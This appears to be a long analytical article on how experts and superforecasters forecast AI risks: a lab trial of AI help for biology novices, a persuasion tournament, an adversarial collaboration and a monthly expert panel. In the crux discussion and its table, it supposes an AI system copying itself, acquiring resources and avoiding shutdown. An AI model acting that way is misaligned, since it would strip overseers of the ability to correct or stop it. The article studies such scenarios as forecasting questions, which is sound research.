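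Moderate errors multiply, as they do in the models of cyberattacks. Someone who expects 65% of people to pass each of three tasks in turn predicts that 27% will pass all three, while someone who expects 40% predicts 6%. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues underestimated how well participants would do at growing cells, which the organisers had thought would require a teacher, and greatly overestimated how well they would do at the other two tasks.

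The trial is much weaker evidence about how much AI multiplies a person's chance of success. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The panel's medians imply a ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25, which lies inside that interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

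The trial also showed signs of a small benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including a warm-up and an extra task, and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It put the benefit for a typical task at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the panel's prediction that a quarter of novices with AI would succeed, but only weakly against its view that AI helps.

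### Virologists and superforecasters

The virologists made the largest errors, although they knew the most about the work. One possible reason is that they were forecasting how beginners would perform, and the beginners virologists usually meet have a supervisor and tested instructions. The trial's participants had neither. The experts Active Site consulted while designing the trial also underestimated how hard beginners would find the tasks.

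Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the AI forecast and 0.179 for the internet forecast. Comparing the superforecasters with all the other experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. None of the four meets the usual standard of 0.05. The researchers also resampled the panel many times, and in more than 75% of the draws the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. They call the order robust on this basis, which seems generous, since up to a quarter of the draws gave a different order.

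Parry and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked individuals by their scores on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists, whereas a random 15 would have included about three. But the questions were correlated, since anyone who expected novices to struggle would have done well on many of them.

The superforecasters were much closer than the virologists on the success rates, and almost exactly right about the internet group, but the trial gives little reason to think they had a better idea of how much AI would help, which is what matters for policy. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, and the virologists' medians imply 10. As a ratio, the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate. The virologists' medians, 40% with AI and 30% without,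 imply a ratio of 1.3, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters were also no better at predicting AI's progress on the virology test, since they too had expected the milestone around 2030.

### From test scores to practical help

The panels underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated what beginners would do with it. These forecasts concerned different steps in the pathway, so both errors are possible at once. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices attempted biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. Some of the benefit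 is therefore lost when novices use the models, before any laboratory work begins, and more is lost in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

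When a forecast combines two probabilities, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In a hypothetical example, AI has an 80% chance of passing a test by some date, and a pass gives a 10% chance that novices become dangerous. The true risk is 8%. A panel that estimates these probabilities at 20% and 40% also arrives at 8%, so its errors don't show in the total. If AI then passes the test, the panel's estimate rises to 40%, while the true risk is 10%. Such an estimate is least reliable just after a milestone, when governments are most likely to consult it.

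The experts' conditional forecasts may contain such an error. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a test, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Practical ability among that many non-experts would be a far more direct sign of danger than a test score, so one would expect the second estimate to be higher. The difference could be noise, or it could reflect the help that an AI system that good at virology might also give trained scientists. Still, the forecasts suggest that the experts saw the test as a close substitute for practical ability, which the trial gives good reason to doubt.

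One remedy is to tie the forecast to a later link in the chain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by individuals or very small groups with six quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, and how likely an attack is to start an epidemic. AI reaches the warning level if a trial shows that it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. If AI reached that level and could also help to plan an attack, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

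By this standard, the Active Site result is reassuring for the models of mid-2025. A rough 95% interval for the difference between its two groups runs from −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes a 10-point increase, and the tasks were easier than making influenza. But the participants had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer and get more practice with AI. On the other hand, the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain unnoticed. Righetti, who also helped to run the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

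### Whether the panel learned or conformed

Three months after their first answers, 65 of the 77 forecasters completed a second survey. By then they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together. The middle half of the original answers had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

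The forecasts fell little given how surprising the trial's result was, but this is defensible because the trial tested only one part of one pathway. The outbreaks being forecast also include accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices and AI.

Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial result and the other forecasts both contributed to the greater consensus, but participants received both, so their effects cannot be separated. If the result had been the main cause, the people it surprised most should have revised their estimates most. Yet among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The share who lowered their estimate was 40%, the same as in the whole group (26 of 65). This pattern gives no sign that surprise drove the revisions, though 15 people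 are too few to settle the matter, and some of them had probably also expected too much from AI.

The nine increases are also hard to attribute to the trial, which gave no obvious reason to think AI was more dangerous than before. Those nine forecasters may have moved towards the group if they started well below the median.

The narrower range in the second survey is weak evidence that the panel knows the risk more precisely. Following the group can be sensible, since other people's forecasts are evidence, particularly if those people have a good record. But the record gave little guidance here, because the 15 best forecasters agreed about what novices could do in a laboratory and still disagreed widely about epidemics. Before the second survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, nearly as wide a range as the whole panel's.

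Organisers could separate the two influences with a small change in design, by revealing the trial result, collecting new estimates, and only then showing participants what the others had said. The institute could also run another check with data it already has, because it asked participants in advance how different trial results would change their estimates of the risk. Someone who learned from the result should have changed their estimate by about as much as they had said they would.

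### Newer models

The trial's result applies to models from mid-2025. Setting it up took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Developers released four new leading models while it was running. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the virology test without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

How much newer models would help a novice depends on what held the participants back. If they lacked manual skill, better advice would change little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. In one core task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. According to their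 notebooks, only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate was 41% among people with a workable plan, compared with 20% among all 60. If everyone had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more capable. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer badly written questions better.

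Other evidence from 2026 suggests that laboratory work remains harder for AI than written tests. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. This was a small company's own test, with one attempt per task and no novice participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) acknowledges that existing tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

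Only another trial with people can show how these strengths and weaknesses combine. Active Site has said that it will repeat its study, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with newer models as a future prospect. In their second survey, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. The forecasters expected too much from the 2025 models and may now expect too little from newer ones, especially if bad advice was the main obstacle. They also said that their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

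## A tournament in which experts and forecasters tried to persuade each other

The laboratory trial soon showed whether virologists or superforecasters had made the closer forecast, but no trial can test the claim that AI will wipe out humanity this century. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried debate instead. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats from AI, engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and climate change, and offered them money to persuade each other.

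The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity's survival. In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone, which gave the organisers a record of what each person believed before the debate. They then compared forecasts within teams, and by the last stage teams were debating one another's conclusions.

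The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward depended on accuracy because a persuasive argument can be wrong. But organisers can measure accuracy only once they know the answers, and for the most important questions they would have to wait 78 years.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

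In an ordinary tournament, organisers pay by the Brier score or a similar rule, so forecasters earn most by stating what they believe. This stops working when payment is decades away. At 5% interest, a promise of $1,000 in 78 years is worth about $22 today, and most participants will not live to collect it. Extinction adds another problem, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% and cares only about money should therefore say 0%, since she can collect only if humanity survives.

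*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting each other's answers. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If team A expects team B to put the risk of extinction at 2%, and B's median turns out to be 3%, A is wrong by one percentage point. Both teams can learn their scores within days.

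The method is meant to reward honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes that the other team is skilled, has the same evidence and is trying to find the truth, her best guess at its answer is her own best guess at the truth. However, if everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, then 5% is the best answer regardless of the evidence. Game theorists call both situations equilibria, because nobody can gain by changing only her own answer. Karger and his co-authors want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, so that only the honest equilibrium remains.

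Even with such rules, a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score higher by ignoring it. The method also can't detect an error that both teams share. For example, the superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035. Predicting that median exactly would have earned a perfect score under reciprocal scoring, even though AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

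Karger and his co-authors accept that predicting opinions is an imperfect substitute for predicting events. They would trust it only where it can be shown to reduce errors or to predict objective outcomes, and they suggest asking for both kinds of prediction on the same questions. They say that accuracy at one is highly correlated with accuracy at the other in the short run. Nobody can check yet whether that also holds for forecasts about 2100.

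The institute tested the idea in the tournament by giving bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better judges of risk, but most estimates of extinction were low, so someone who assumed that others agreed with them would have scored better if their own estimate was low, whoever was right about the danger.

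### Four months of debate

The experts' and forecasters' median estimates for 2100 differed widely, especially on AI. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

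The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups agreed most closely about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their views on AI did not come only from knowledge of AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

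The format may have been partly to blame. In comments below the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also said that most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another had wanted video calls to examine people's assumptions. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

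Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as a major threat. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea that the world could end this century. So the table is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe, but it still shows that two informed groups could argue for months and still disagree widely.

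### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 questions, and the institute scored them that September. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
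| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question, on which the ratio between the two columns was between 2 and 4. If the four questions had been independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

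The experts' forecasts of climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their smaller errors on AI may owe something to a general optimism about their own fields.

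Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average participant ahead of about five sixths of the others.

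Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such rules are useless for judging a danger without precedent, because they never predict one, but anyone who claims skill at forecasting should be able to at least match them.

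### Short-run accuracy and long-run judgement

The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the risks in 2100, so their accuracy gave no reason to give one view more weight. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill may still matter for long-run questions despite this result. Participants' scores differed little, and with only 38 questions, luck could account for much of the difference. Suppose the true correlation between skill and estimates of AI risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so researchers would miss it about half the time.

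There is also little research on how far into the future forecasting skill extends. In one large comparison involving superforecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites work in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though with much less accuracy than over two years. A forecast for 2100 covers about three times that 25-year period.

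The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Questions like this are closer to what the two sides disagree about, but an expert could be right that such systems will arrive and still be wrong about whether they will kill anyone.

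### Twenty-two people look for a question that would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The organisers expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Many of the concerned group worked on AI safety, and most were recommended by the effective altruism community or by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

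Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is so strict that an AI disaster that killed seven billion people would not meet it if the survivors recovered.

The sceptics first read a set of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. Nearly all the cruxes had to resolve by 2030, so that the answers would come early enough to be useful.

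Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions that participants studied for about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these two figures to calculate the risk if it did not happen.

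Rosenberg and colleagues use an example to show what counted as a good crux. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. By the researchers' measure, the answer to this question would give Alice only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Yet the question would rank among the concerned group's best cruxes.

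The median answers for five of the questions were as follows:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
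| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Careful thinkers agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue intended goals | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The two sides expected very different things by 2030, but few of the outcomes would bring them close together. The first event in the table was one of the best cruxes, yet learning whether it happened would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

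A gap measured in percentage points can also hide large changes in the sceptics' views. The medians started at 25% and 0.1%, a ratio of 250. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the typical sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%. The ratio would fall to 25, but the gap would shrink only from 24.9 points to 24.

Sceptics also can't expect to change their minds very often. Like the epidemic forecasts, their estimates have to be consistent, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give herself at most a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. If both sides thought a single question was likely to end their disagreement, their estimates would already be closer together.

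The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Participants did not say how they would react if several surprising things happened together, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists as a question it did not answer. A sceptic might treat one demonstration of dangerous behaviour as a curiosity but see a pattern after five. The results therefore don't show that everything observable by 2030 would explain only 5% of the gap.

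Some popular topics were nearly irrelevant to people's estimates. The median person on each side would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year or if the government required companies to test AI before release. Poorly worded questions explain some of these results. For example, both sides cared whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources, but the question asked about four published examples of such behaviour, which many thought would be too easy to produce.

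Each side's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become far more worried if superforecasters did, but the typical sceptic would not react if well-known AI safety researchers became less worried. Trusting one's peers in this way can be reasonable, but it makes a group slow to change its views, because each member may be waiting for the others.

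### What remained

By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The most worried sceptic's estimate was 2%, still below the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that spring, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

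The strict definition of catastrophe was not the main source of disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

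The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. The dispute may therefore be partly about timing, but some of the agreement arises because the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery. As several participants stressed, there is also no track record for forecasts a thousand years ahead.

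The sceptics took the danger seriously. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. On that view, resolving the disagreement over probabilities would make little difference to what governments should do.

### Why they did not converge

If the two sides disagreed because they had different evidence, sharing it should have brought them closer, and they shared a great deal. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. For instance, the concerned participants understood that the sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard, and the sceptics understood that commercial pressure could lead developers to cut corners.

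Still, people can summarise an argument without being able to judge it. Some sceptics admitted that they didn't know enough about technical questions, and some participants on both sides felt misunderstood. The superforecasters in the tournament had also underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. Missing knowledge may therefore explain part of the gap. It explains less of the gap by 2023, when both sides expected very powerful AI this century.

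Different starting assumptions fit the results better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted real demonstrations of harm. The concerned group gave theory more weight.

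With starting points this far apart, people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose both sides see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Under the rules of probability, a sceptic at 0.1% should move to 0.5%, and a concerned person at 25% should move to 62.5%. The gap grows from 25 percentage points to 62. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

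The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same starting probabilities cannot knowingly disagree once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that people in practice may not share the same starting probabilities. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the sceptics and the concerned group should base their starting probabilities on the slow pace of historical change or on the extinction of other mammals.

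Disagreement also commonly persists when opponents can run experiments. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations, in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could collect data on their dispute, whereas participants in the AI tournament could not observe the outcome they were arguing about.

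The remaining explanation is that people had little to gain from changing their minds. Karger and colleagues favour a version of this, suggesting that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of soon being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

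Different starting assumptions could also explain both findings, because such assumptions matter most where evidence is thin, and people commonly expect others to think as they do. The sceptics faced no more risk of embarrassment than the concerned group, so the explanation applies equally to their very low estimates. In the follow-up, the organisers paid participants by the hour, which rewarded effort but not accurate forecasts about 2100. They didn't vary the payments, so the experiment didn't test whether stronger rewards would have changed anyone's mind.

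The cruxes offer a better test, because participants recorded in 2023 how much each answer would change their estimates. If they change their estimates as they said they would once the answers are known, that would count against the idea that they were merely defending their positions. If a sceptic sees the demonstration she asked for and does not change her estimate, or a concerned participant stays just as worried after years without that demonstration, weak incentives become a more plausible explanation.

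## A monthly panel on AI and the effect of question wording

To learn whether people change their estimates as evidence arrives, researchers have to ask them again. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to do this. It started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, sending new questions each month to 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in 92 words on average.

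For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess, which let Murphy and colleagues separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Each accounted for about half of the total variation. Profession explained little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 showed statistically significant differences, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. An organiser who balances economists and engineers may therefore still miss most of the disagreement among experts.

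### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In the first survey, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. An ability counted if an AI system had it at a reasonable cost and as reliably as a professional, whether or not anyone used it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human does better |
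| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |

The institute announced in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Within days, critics raised two main objections on an online forum.

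One objection was that even the slow scenario described very capable AI. Panellists who expected little progress after 2025 had no lower option, so "slow" grouped them with panellists who expected working household robots. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, panellists interpreted the same description very differently.

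The labels may also have influenced respondents. Calling a scenario "slow" suggests a sensible person would expect at least that much progress, and respondents may take the middle option as normal. About half of the average expert's answer went to the moderate scenario, but that could be what the experts believed. To find out, the institute would have to give randomly chosen panellists a different set of options.

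Wording has large effects in other surveys. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

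### Why a share of votes is not a probability

The other objection was that the 23% was not a probability. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best match in a survey in December 2030. It chose this wording because it needed an outcome it could score, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been.

Suppose a panellist, Ines, thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, because some people will judge the evidence differently. She should predict that 26% will vote "rapid" (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). Suppose another panellist, Jonas, is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 26% of the panel will vote "rapid". He gives the same answer as Ines, although she thinks there is a 20% chance that "rapid" will win a majority and he thinks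 there is none.

The difference matters most for people who think rapid progress is very unlikely. Someone who gives it a 2% chance and expects the same voting behaviour as Ines should answer 11.6%. If all the experts had reasoned like Ines, an average answer of 23% would mean an average probability of about 16%. The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Ines should say 26% if the institute squares the errors, but 10%, the share she thinks most likely, if it uses the size of the error without squaring.

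Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had simply given his probability of rapid progress. Others may have done the same, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions. In another early survey, so many panellists misunderstood a question about AI tutoring in schools that Murphy and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

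The institute accepted the criticism of its reporting, and by early December it had revised the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. It defended the question, partly because a panellist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict how the others will vote. The critics suggested asking for both a personal probability and a predicted vote, which would have kept this benefit and also shown what each panellist believed.

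The institute also argued that its main findings did not depend on this one question. This is a reasonable defence of its conclusion that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies, some of whom predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the median date.

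This question does ask for a probability, but the date is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panellists assumed the milestone would be reached before 2100 when they gave the date. The heading above the result gives 2050 without this condition. Together, the two medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

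### A major harm event by 2050

In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

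The word "or" matters because meeting either threshold is enough, as in the study of 272 experts, which used the same financial threshold but set the other at more than a million deaths. A single train crash or hospital failure could kill 50 people, so someone can consistently expect such an event while thinking a global catastrophe very unlikely. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Combined with their first answers, this implies a chance of roughly one in three by that year.

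The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also gives the median expert's estimates for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of more than 12. Panellists had to assume each scenario, so the problem with votes does not arise here. However, the table has no row for someone who expects less progress than "slow". Like the conditional forecasts of an epidemic, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of faster AI.

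The following month, the institute used the same kind of comparison to ask about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Experts therefore associated rapid progress with both a higher risk of catastrophe and far fewer deaths from these diseases, so asking about only one would have given a partial picture of their expectations.

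### Forecasts that events overtook

Within months, AI had overtaken one of the panel's forecasts about its abilities and almost caught up with another:

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 14% solved in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

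The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the set contained only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, but not always the same one, so together they had solved three.

Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. The research organisation Epoch AI scored a separate set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Rapid improvement in AI models also contributed to both of the panel's results, so they provide less evidence about the forecasters' skill than two independent results would.

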